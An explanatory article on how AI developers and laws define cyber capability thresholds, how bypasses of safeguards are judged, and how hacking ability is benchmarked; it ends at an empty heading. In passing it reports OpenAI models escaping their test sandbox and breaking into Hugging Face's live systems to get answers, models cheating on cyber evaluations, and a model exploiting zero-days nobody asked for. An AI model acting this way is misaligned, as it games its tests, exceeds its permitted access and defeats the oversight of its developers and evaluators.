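# Cyber capability thresholds for frontier AI models, and when one way past the safeguards leads a government to act

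## What a cyber capability threshold is for

A cyber capability threshold is a stated level of hacking ability at which an AI model's developer, or a government, requires extra safeguards or limits on who may use the model. These thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of large developers. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the thresholds that six members had in force in January 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

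In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability threshold describes what an AI system could help someone do, or do on its own, that would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It commits not to release a model that has reached its "High" level until safeguards have reduced that risk far enough. At "Critical", the next level up, the duty to have safeguards begins while the model is still in development. This wording may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

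The main reason to wait for a threshold, rather than put heavy safeguards on every model, is that safeguards also block legitimate work. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, runs alongside safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that when it tightened these safeguards that month, the new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one had. A threshold lets a developer release weaker models with light safeguards. It also commits the developer in writing, before anyone knows how the next model will turn out, to act once a model is capable enough to require it.

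### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the stages of an attack

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that an attacker could use. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen official definitions, many of which cover weak procedures as well as weak code. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sorts vulnerabilities by origin into flaws, features and user error. Flaws are behaviour that the designers never intended. Features work as designed but still help an attacker, such as the macros in Microsoft Word documents that criminals have used to download malware. User error includes leaving a default password unchanged. Debates about AI models mostly concern software flaws, which a model can look for by reading code.

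An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability. For example, if a program mishandles a certain input, a working tool that uses that input to take over the machine is an exploit, while a report describing the problem is not. Developers distinguish between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it when they set thresholds.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. This is close to official US usage: NIST's entry for *zero day attack* describes an attack on a "previously unknown" vulnerability. But Red Hat, a software company, warns that the term has no strict definition and that people also use it for any unpatched flaw, published or not. The Frontier Model Forum found that nearly every developer's framework treats zero-day discovery as a major marker, so the choice of definition can decide whether a model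 has reached a threshold. If a model builds an exploit for a publicly known but unpatched flaw, it has produced a zero-day exploit under the looser usage but not under NIST's.

Zero-days are dangerous partly because they are scarce. In 2016, according to the NCSC, they sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds, and mainly the more capable and better-funded attackers used them. Once a zero-day becomes public, others write reusable tools for it, sometimes within days, and anyone can download them. Those tools and weaker AI models form the baseline of what an attacker could use anyway. Uplift is how much more a given model enables the attacker to do. A model that can only repeat published attacks offers little uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming to an outsider, whereas one that finds zero-days on request supplies something that used to be very expensive.

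An exploit is still not an attack. The NCSC divides most attacks into four stages:

1. Survey: the attacker studies the target for possible weaknesses, using network scans, public records and social media.
2. Delivery: he gets into a position to use a weakness, for example by sending an email with a malicious attachment.
3. Breach: he exploits the vulnerability and gains some form of unauthorised access.
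4. Affect: he does what he came for, such as stealing data, redirecting payments or wiping machines. This often means first taking over more accounts and more computers from the foothold he has.

Attackers may repeat the stages of a cyberattack many times, and failure at any one can stop the whole attempt. So a model that excels at one stage may help attackers little if they already find that stage easy, but a great deal if they usually get stuck there. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, complained that existing tests were ad hoc and lacked systematic reasoning about the phases of an attack. They proposed examining the whole chain of stages.

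An AI system has already run most of that chain against a real company. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment. They exploited vulnerabilities, gained higher privileges, moved from machine to machine and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts the episode. It also describes the general worry behind thresholds, that AI can find and exploit flaws faster, and in greater numbers, than teams of human experts can.

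### Why the same skill serves both sides

Cyber skill is dual use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic gives the example of scanning code for flaws. An engineer at a bank can give a model the code of a program the bank relies on, ask what is wrong with it, and repair the flaw the model finds. A thief with a copy of the same program can send the identical request, receive the identical answer, and learn where to break in. The text of the request does not show which of them sent it. For the riskier kinds of security work, Anthropic argues that the difference between legitimate and harmful use lies in who is doing the work and with whose permission, and a classifier reading the conversation usually cannot determine either.

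Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, has little defensive use, and fixing a known bug has little offensive use. Finding vulnerabilities can help both attackers and defenders, and people disagree about which it helps more. The security profession has long held that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly helps defenders more, and the US government has taken the same view, as Anthropic points out. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 therefore aims to let the model find flaws that other widely available models can also find, but to block it from searching for flaws that only top experts could find and from automatically writing exploits.

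The argument for disclosing security flaws assumes that they will be repaired before anyone exploits them, and a strong model makes that assumption less safe. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to company figures reported in NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI had sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Finding an unknown flaw allows it to be repaired, but until the repair reaches every machine, anyone else who finds the flaw can use it to break in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window",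 a brief period in which AI may favour the defence. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that view because it sells the tools, though the view could still be right.

Dual use also limits what a threshold can reasonably require. Banning every model above a certain skill level would take the best repair tool away from defenders, so developers whose models cross a threshold tend to ask who should have access and under what conditions. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" and offered it to customers it had approved for authorised security work.

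### Capability and accessible capability

When people argue about how dangerous a model is, they are often answering different questions. Capability thresholds concern capability, which is what the model can do with its safeguards off. A safeguard test measures accessible capability, which is what a particular user can get from the version they can buy.

A model's underlying ability can be far greater than what its safeguards let users do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both from June 2026, share one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 as having no such unique offensive capabilities.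 Both descriptions can be true, but only because the one about Fable 5 applies to the model with its safeguards in place.

The research literature has clumsier names for the pair: pre-mitigation and post-mitigation evaluation. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that companies should publish both, which at the time they rarely did. Testing only the guarded product misses what happens if the guard fails, whether through a bypass, through a service that lets customers retrain the model, or through theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Testing only the unguarded model leaves open whether a monitored service could offer it safely. Combining the two results gives four cases:

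| | The product reliably refuses dangerous requests | The product often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found with safeguards off** | Minimal risk; probably safe to release, even with the weights published | Perhaps safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability found with safeguards off** | Perhaps safe as a restricted service; the developer must not publish the weights and must guard against theft | No release of any kind until the safeguards improve |

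The scheme is useful, but it doesn't account for degrees of refusal, which matter a good deal here. A product that refuses almost every dangerous request but complies when a user applies one particular technique fits in neither column, and the table includes no guidance on what to do with it.

Both kinds of test also give only a lower bound on the danger, because a capability test can miss skills that the testers failed to draw out, and a safeguard test covers only the bypasses that the testers thought of. Even turning the safeguards off is difficult. Meta reported cyber tests of its models "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues noted that the models still refused requests, which suggests that some safety training was still at work and that the scores understated what the models could do. Removing safeguards more thoroughly is also risky. OpenAI acknowledges that its models that broke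 into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full cyber risk.

### Two uses of "elicit"

The word "elicit" makes the confusion worse because it describes both testing a model's capabilities and getting past its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's report uses it for testers who give a model hacking tools to see its best performance ("eliciting maximal cyber capabilities") and also for users whom safeguards are meant to prevent from "eliciting" help with attacks. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, likewise defines safeguards as measures against users "eliciting harmful information or actions". A headline that researchers have elicited an exploit from a model could mean either that a laboratory spent weeks with the safeguards off, which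 bears on the threshold, or that somebody got the exploit out of the public product, which bears on the safeguards.

It helps to use separate terms for drawing out a model's capabilities and getting past its safeguards. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, and an elicitation route is one method of drawing out a capability. A safeguard is any measure that stops users from getting dangerous help from a model that is able to give it. A bypass, which many sources call a jailbreak, is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Elicitation and bypasses can still overlap, since someone who gets past the safeguards may accidentally find a capability that no tester had seen. Outsiders can also draw new abilities out of an old model by building better software around it, a possibility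 that the AI Security Institute lists separately from new ways to "circumvent safeguards".

### The chain of decisions

With the terms apart, the path from a written threshold to a government order is easier to follow. It runs through seven decisions.

1. Define the level. Somebody writes down which hacking abilities count as dangerous, and for whom.
2. Test the model. Evaluators set it tasks drawn from real attacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often do this before adding safeguards, again afterwards, and once more close to release.
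3. Elicit its full ability. Evaluators supply tools, time and computing power, so that a failure reflects the model and not a stingy set-up.
4. Declare whether the model has crossed the threshold. No single test settles this, so people have to weigh the evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI would go only as far as "cannot rule out" for its Astra model at the Critical level; on 1 September, with more evidence, it declared the threshold met in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.
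5. Restrict access, add safeguards, or do both.
6. Test the safeguards. The AI Security Institute advises developers to state first what the safeguards must prevent, then to gather evidence, partly from outsiders, and to keep reassessing after release because new bypasses appear.
7. Respond when somebody reports a bypass.

Whoever judges a reported bypass needs to know how capable the underlying model is, how much of that capability the technique releases, and what an attacker could have obtained without the model. If the threshold was vague or testers made only a half-hearted effort to elicit the model's capabilities, the judge won't reliably know how capable it is. A bypass is an embarrassment if the model is weak but may be an emergency if the model is above the threshold. Even then, it may release nothing that free tools do not already provide, and the evidence needed to tell can be slow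 to gather. According to Anthropic, neither developers nor governments had an agreed standard for making this judgment as of June 2026.

On 12 June 2026, after learning of a reported bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass, one that unlocks a specific behaviour and little else, should not be grounds for recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people.

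## Writing the threshold: how developers and laws define a dangerous level

Each large AI developer writes its own definition of a dangerous level of hacking ability, and the definitions differ enough that a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Laws in Europe and the United States mostly leave this definition to the companies. OpenAI's definition is the most specific, and in 2026 the company had to apply it to a model that might meet its highest level.

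### OpenAI's two levels

Under the current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, dated 15 April 2025, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks" that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. OpenAI gives two examples. A model could automate end-to-end attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or it could automate both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that are useful in real operations. End-to-end means that the model carries an attack from the first look at the target to the final damage. A hardened target is a system whose owners have closed the easy ways in, for instance by patching promptly and switching off unused services. Because OpenAI introduces the two examples with "including", a model that removed a bottleneck in another way would presumably count as well.

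A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, when equipped with tools, it can find flaws and, "without human intervention", build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when given "only a high level desired goal".

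At the High level, OpenAI expects more of the attacks that already happen, because automation lets attackers run many at once and may shift the balance in their favor. At the Critical level, it expects a new kind of attack, in which one actor breaks into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself, using methods that nobody has prepared for.

The High entry also covers danger from the model itself. Fifteen months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI warned that a High model that could also pursue a long task without direction might get past the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring that constrain it, and that the company could then lose its ability to track every other risk. Besides safeguards before release, High therefore requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. Under the much shorter Critical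 entry, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would be adequate.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios reported a rewrite in August 2026, but at that stage OpenAI had only promised one. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company "will evolve" the framework, though OpenAI already had early evidence that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI judged Astra by the old Critical definition, except that the first condition no longer mentioned that the model has tools. It is unclear whether OpenAI meant anything by the omission.

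At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework for its new training rules. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to proceed with, and OpenAI wants one before each major training run. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. Those changes concern how OpenAI handles a dangerous model. As far as the public record shows, it had not published a new definition of High or Critical by then, so the April 2025 wording still stood.

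### Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets each one by tracing the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of abilities the model would need. In the September 2025 edition, a model reached the cyber level if it gave enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1, from April 2026, still includes a cyber level.

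Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment is due. It bases them on test results, expert opinion and other information. When a model crosses one, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier, "tracked capability levels", for risks that are significant but less than severe. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that speed up AI research or act against their developers' intentions. Cyber has no tracked level, although Google DeepMind may add more. A model with moderate hacking skills therefore reaches no formal level at Google DeepMind, though OpenAI might already rate it High.

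Meta changed its test in April 2026, when it announced an update to its *Frontier AI Framework* under a new name, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous". Both versions start from catastrophic outcomes and work back to the scenarios that could produce them. In the first, the cyber outcomes included the automated compromise of a corporate network with best-practice protection, and the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders could patch them. The test in that version was whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. In the new version, it is enough that the model would "substantially contribute", and Meta measures the contribution as uplift.

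The new wording should cover more models, since a model can contribute a great deal to an attack that somebody could also have managed without it. But Meta also changed what happens when a model reaches the critical threshold. It used to promise to stop development if it could not reduce the risk, and now promises to carry out a listed set of measures.

Unlike the other developers, Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold, so far as the public record shows. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not for hacking. Anthropic still tests hacking ability and decides what to do model by model. Its policy for Claude Fable 5 works as an informal threshold because it separates flaws that other models can find from those that only top experts could. This test is usable, but it governs only what one product may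 do. It doesn't serve the main purpose of a written threshold, which is to commit the developer to something about its next model.

### Four choices behind the wording

Anyone who writes a cyber threshold has to decide whether to measure a model's absolute ability or its uplift, whose attacks to worry about, how much a human may help, and how well defended the target must be.

| | Ability or uplift | Who gets the help | Human involvement | Target |
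|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, High** | Mixed: automation that removes "existing" bottlenecks | Unspecified | The model automates the work | "Reasonably hardened", or any with relevant flaws |
| **OpenAI, Critical** | Absolute ability | Unspecified | None, or only a goal | Hardened; "many" critical systems under the first condition |
| **Google DeepMind** (2025 wording) | Uplift, judged by the harm it adds | Unspecified | No autonomy needed | Unspecified, but the attack must be high-impact |
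| **Meta** | Uplift towards a scenario | Scenarios separate skilled from unskilled attackers (first edition) | Automated (first edition) | Well-protected networks and software (first edition) |
| **Anthropic**, informal | Compared with other available models and top experts | Any user of the product | The safeguards block automated exploit-writing | Unspecified |

The most important choice is whether a threshold measures a model's ability or its uplift. If five companies release equally skilled models in the same month, each model adds almost nothing compared with the other four, so none crosses an uplift threshold, even though together they have changed what attackers can do. A threshold based on absolute ability avoids this problem, but as free models improve, it ends up covering systems weaker than what anyone can download. Restricting those systems inconveniences defenders without stopping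 any attackers.

OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons deals with this by fixing a date. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The cyber threshold names neither a date nor a type of user. However, 2021 also appears in the "net new" test, which a risk must pass before OpenAI tracks it. The harm must be one that nobody could cause at the same scale or cost with existing tools and without frontier AI, and OpenAI gives tools from 2021 as the example. On that reading, a risk can still count as net new this year even if somebody released a hacking model for free last year.

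Competition matters again when OpenAI decides which safeguards to require. If it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind has a looser version of this idea. It reasons that where similarly capable public models have few protections, releasing one more probably adds little risk. The argument is sound for any single release, but if every developer used it, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's extra conditions are meant to prevent that.

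The kind of danger a threshold can detect depends on which users it considers. Helping novices increases the number of attackers, while helping experts makes the worst attacks worse. For biology, OpenAI puts these at separate levels, with novices at High and experts at Critical. For cyber, it relies on automation to cover both, which makes some sense because software that runs a whole attack requires little skill from the person who starts it. But this approach could miss a model that automates nothing and still makes a mediocre hacker considerably better.

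How early a threshold gives warning depends on how much human help it allows and how hard the target is. A model does not meet the first condition for Critical if even one step needs a human expert. But a criminal group with one good engineer can supply that step itself.

### One imaginary model under each framework

Is a model dangerous if it can read code and reliably report serious flaws that nobody knew about, but needs a skilled person to turn one into a working exploit?

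The model isn't Critical under OpenAI's definition, because the first condition requires finished exploits without human help and the second requires a whole attack, and the model can do neither. Whether it is High is harder to settle. It doesn't meet either of OpenAI's examples, since it automates discovery but not exploitation and cannot run an attack from start to finish, so it could qualify only under the general phrase about removing bottlenecks. If attackers mainly lack fresh flaws and have plenty of people who can exploit them, the model removes a bottleneck and is High. If they mainly lack people who can write exploits, it doesn't. The wording alone can't decide this, because the answer depends on which of the two is scarce among criminals.

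OpenAI later explained, in December 2025, that by High it meant models that can develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", or that can "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations". The imaginary model, which gives a human team a supply of unknown flaws, could well meaningfully assist such an operation. It may therefore fit OpenAI's explanation of High without meeting the formal definition.

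Google DeepMind's test depends on how much extra harm the model would cause. The model would probably reach an alert threshold, and the company would then have to estimate who would use the flaws and how much damage they could do before the patches arrived. It could reasonably decide either way. Meta's old test is easier to apply. State agencies and expensive specialists already find such flaws, so the model does not uniquely enable an attack, except perhaps for groups that could never have hired those specialists. Under Meta's new test, the model might well contribute substantially, because finding the flaw is most of the work in many scenarios. The change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" could therefore put the same model over the threshold.

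Under Anthropic's rules for Fable 5, the model may go on reporting flaws that other public models can also find, but the safeguards should block searches for flaws that only top experts could find. Of the four approaches, only this one treats finding flaws as dangerous in itself, whether or not the model can also exploit them.

I think the imaginary model should be restricted if the flaws it finds are severe and hard to spot, regardless of how well it writes exploits, because attackers can hire skilled people to write them.

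### What the laws add

The main laws on frontier AI describe the kind of harm that counts rather than setting a level of hacking ability. They leave each developer to work out which capabilities would let a model cause that harm. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government instead sets its own classified threshold.

Europe's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks, including cyber offence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet these rules and California's, describes cyber offence as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". A model might do this by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or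 significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. The European definition therefore covers models that help either novices or experts, and it does not require the model to act alone.

The Code then has each developer divide the risk into tiers of its own. OpenAI has three for cyber:

- Tier 1 covers models that offer no more than public resources do, or that give material technical help with known methods of attack.
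- Tier 2 is close to High, with one addition: the model must give substantial uplift "to small organizations".
- Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word.

The imaginary model is hard to place here as well. It finds unknown flaws, which is more than help with known methods, so Tier 1 seems too low. Whether it reaches Tier 2 depends on whether the small organization employs somebody who can write exploits. The scale may also have too few tiers. The Code expects developers to define at least one tier that their model has not yet reached, but OpenAI's cyber scheme has nothing above Tier 3, so a model that meets the Critical definition has no higher tier left to reach.

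California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also relies on company documents. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which OpenAI's governance framework puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

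That is far below the Preparedness Framework's bar for severe harm; the financial figure alone is at least a hundred times smaller. One would expect lower thresholds, since a much less capable model should be able to cause the smaller harm. Yet Tier 3 is the same as Critical, and Tier 2 is nearly the same as High. OpenAI seems to have carried its existing levels over into the new document. This fits its announcement, where it says the governance framework "applies relevant parts" of the older approach to specific legal duties. It is also possible, but seems less likely, that the levels match because the ability that makes a billion-dollar attack possible also makes a far larger one possible.

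The cyberattack clause in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack falls outside that clause, however much damage it does. The imaginary model also falls outside it, because a human has to finish its work. On this point, the California definition is closer to OpenAI's Critical level than to High, whereas the European Code covers human attackers with AI help.

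The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered cyberattacks less directly, without listing them. It covered cases where a model acts with no meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and causes at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, close to California's approach, in which developers publish their own safety frameworks and the state holds them to those frameworks.

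According to the trade publication CIO Dive, the California rules OpenAI was responding to require developers to disclose how they manage risk, while the EU rules require technical documentation for officials to review. OpenAI's governance framework commits the company to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, and to reassess the framework at least once a year. Disclosure like this lets outsiders catch a company that quietly lowers its standard. But a law that punishes developers for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write rules that are hard to break.

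### Who decides what "hardened" means

One objection to all these thresholds is that their key terms have no fixed meaning. They don't specify how well defended a system must be to count as "reasonably hardened", how many systems are "many", or when a contribution is "substantial". If the developer settles these questions after seeing the test results, the threshold constrains it very little, and the developer stands to lose a great deal of money by deciding that its model has crossed the threshold.

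The decision procedures do little to ease this concern. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's own leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which senior management can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Google DeepMind may also change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

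Companies differ even in what they rate. OpenAI tests for High and Critical with a version of the model that almost never refuses, so the result describes the model's underlying ability. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* rates a model as "moderate or lower risk" based on its test results and safeguards together, and only for use inside Meta's own AI product. Both are reasonable things to measure, but a "High" from OpenAI and a "moderate" from Meta don't show that OpenAI's model is better at hacking.

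Developers supplement their vague definitions with numbers. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that it fixes in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. It does not rely on those scores alone, because a test only approximates the real danger. The company argues that a low score can help to rule a level out, but a high one does not prove that the model has reached it. A definition based on test scores would be precise, but it would become useless once models outgrew the test. The term "hardened" has the advantage that its meaning becomes more demanding as defences improve.

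OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. Applied consistently, this practice would make vague definitions work against the developer, because a level is harder to rule out when it is unclear what counts as hardened. Astra is some evidence that OpenAI does err on the side of caution, since it began restricting work on the model when it had only preliminary signs.

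I find the case for relying on judgment convincing, but the case for leaving that judgment to the developer much less so. Courts apply words like "reasonable" every day, but judges are independent of the defendant. OpenAI's definitions come with no scores that an outsider could check. In the governance framework, OpenAI cites its past caution as an example but doesn't promise to repeat it. It will bring in outside evaluators if it itself decides that a model needs deeper testing and if they are "available and feasible".

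OpenAI no longer defends company policies as sufficient. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its proposal for federal legislation, argues that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments, individual company policies, and isolated regulatory interventions". A law could keep the flexible wording but take the final decision away from the developer by having an independent body run the tests or review the developer's conclusion.

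## Testing what a model can do in an attack

Testers cannot have a model attack a working hospital or power company, so they use substitutes. The easiest to make is a set of written questions. The most realistic is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. A range matches the attacks that the thresholds describe much more closely, but it can take months to build, so testers have hundreds of small tasks and only a handful of realistic ones.

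### Questions and puzzles

In a knowledge test, evaluators ask a model hundreds of questions and a program marks the answers. The AI Security Institute describes this as a common way to assess a model quickly. A high score shows that an attacker could use the model as a reference book, but not that the model could carry out anything it describes. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which models scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20% to 40% on multi-step tasks against an opponent.

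A capture-the-flag puzzle, or CTF, tests whether the model can use what it knows. The organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, inside a program or machine with a deliberate weakness. A player who finds and exploits the weakness can read the flag, and submitting it proves success, which makes scoring cheap and objective. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its puzzles and similar small tasks by the experience a person would need. In a 70-task set that it uses to compare models over time, 18 tasks suit someone technical with little security background, 25 an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten, and 8 an expert with more than ten, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

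Models have climbed these levels quickly. Success on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that came before Mythos 5, succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On Cybench, a public set of CTF puzzles, Anthropic reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. When several models score above 90%, a test is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

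A good CTF score shows that a model can find and exploit a weakness in a small target when it knows that a weakness is there. In a real attack, it would not have that assurance. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved away from public CTFs because they lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. *CyScenarioBench*, from the security company Irregular, reports that models that did well on individual tasks often failed when they had to put those tasks in order, choose between branches of a plan or recover from their own mistakes. This finding suggests that single-task tests overstate the risk from models that cannot combine their skills, although Irregular concludes that such tests understate the risk.

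Scores can also be too high because the model cheated. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents look up published solutions. A model that copies the flag from a write-up hasn't shown any hacking skill. Breaking into the grading system does take a lot of skill, as OpenAI's models showed when they attacked Hugging Face for test answers, but it isn't the skill the puzzle was meant to measure. Evaluators therefore have to check how the model got the flag as well as whether it got one.

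### Known flaws in real software

Tests that use old flaws from real programs are more realistic than puzzles with planted flaws, because the code is larger and wasn't designed as a puzzle. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) contains 920 such tasks, mostly from historical flaws in popular open-source software. An agent, meaning a model that can run tools and act on the results, has to find the flaw, write an input that triggers it, and then write a patch. Triggering a flaw may only crash the program, which falls far short of giving an attacker control of it. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests the next step by giving the agent a known vulnerability and checking whether it can build a working exploit, with defences that the testers can switch on or off.

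High scores on these tests suggest that a model could shorten the time between a flaw's announcement and the first attacks on unpatched machines. That is a serious ability, but a different one from discovering zero-days.

The choice of benchmark matters too, because a model can appear to have mastered exploit-writing on one test and score much lower on another. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got a perfect score on ExploitBench, another test of building exploits for known vulnerabilities. *GPT-6 Astra Security Implications* (Howroyd, 2026), a security vendor's guide, reports second-hand that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym.

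Tests that use old flaws can also be contaminated, because descriptions, patches and sometimes finished exploits are on the internet, and a model may have read them during training. To reduce this risk, OpenAI built an internal test from serious vulnerabilities that had only recently become public. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find, Campus Technology reports. Finding zero-days is a more dangerous skill than the one the test was meant to measure.

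### Unknown flaws in real software

Asking a model to find new flaws in real products avoids the contamination problem, because there is no published answer to remember. It is also the closest match to the first condition of OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns zero-day exploits. Irregular's FrontierCyber sets models concrete security goals on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

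| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | none solved | none solved |

Astra is clearly ahead overall, and the unsolved Elite challenges leave room to measure better models. But the difficulty labels don't predict AI performance well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Either there are too few challenges for these differences to mean much, or different things make a target hard for models than for people. Either way, it isn't safe to assume that a model that fails the Medium challenges will also fail the Hard ones.

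Success on a test like this is strong evidence, because a new working exploit against a real product is what a threshold on zero-days describes. Failure is much weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many flaws a given program contains. A model that finds none may lack skill, or the program may have none to find.

Automatic scoring can also miss discoveries. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark at Fudan University that includes 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Eighteen were zero-days that the team knew about but had not made public. The scoring program counts only flaws on the team's list, but during the tests agents also found genuine flaws that were not on it, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular tool for generating images. Those finds may matter more to a defender than the official score.

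### Cyber ranges

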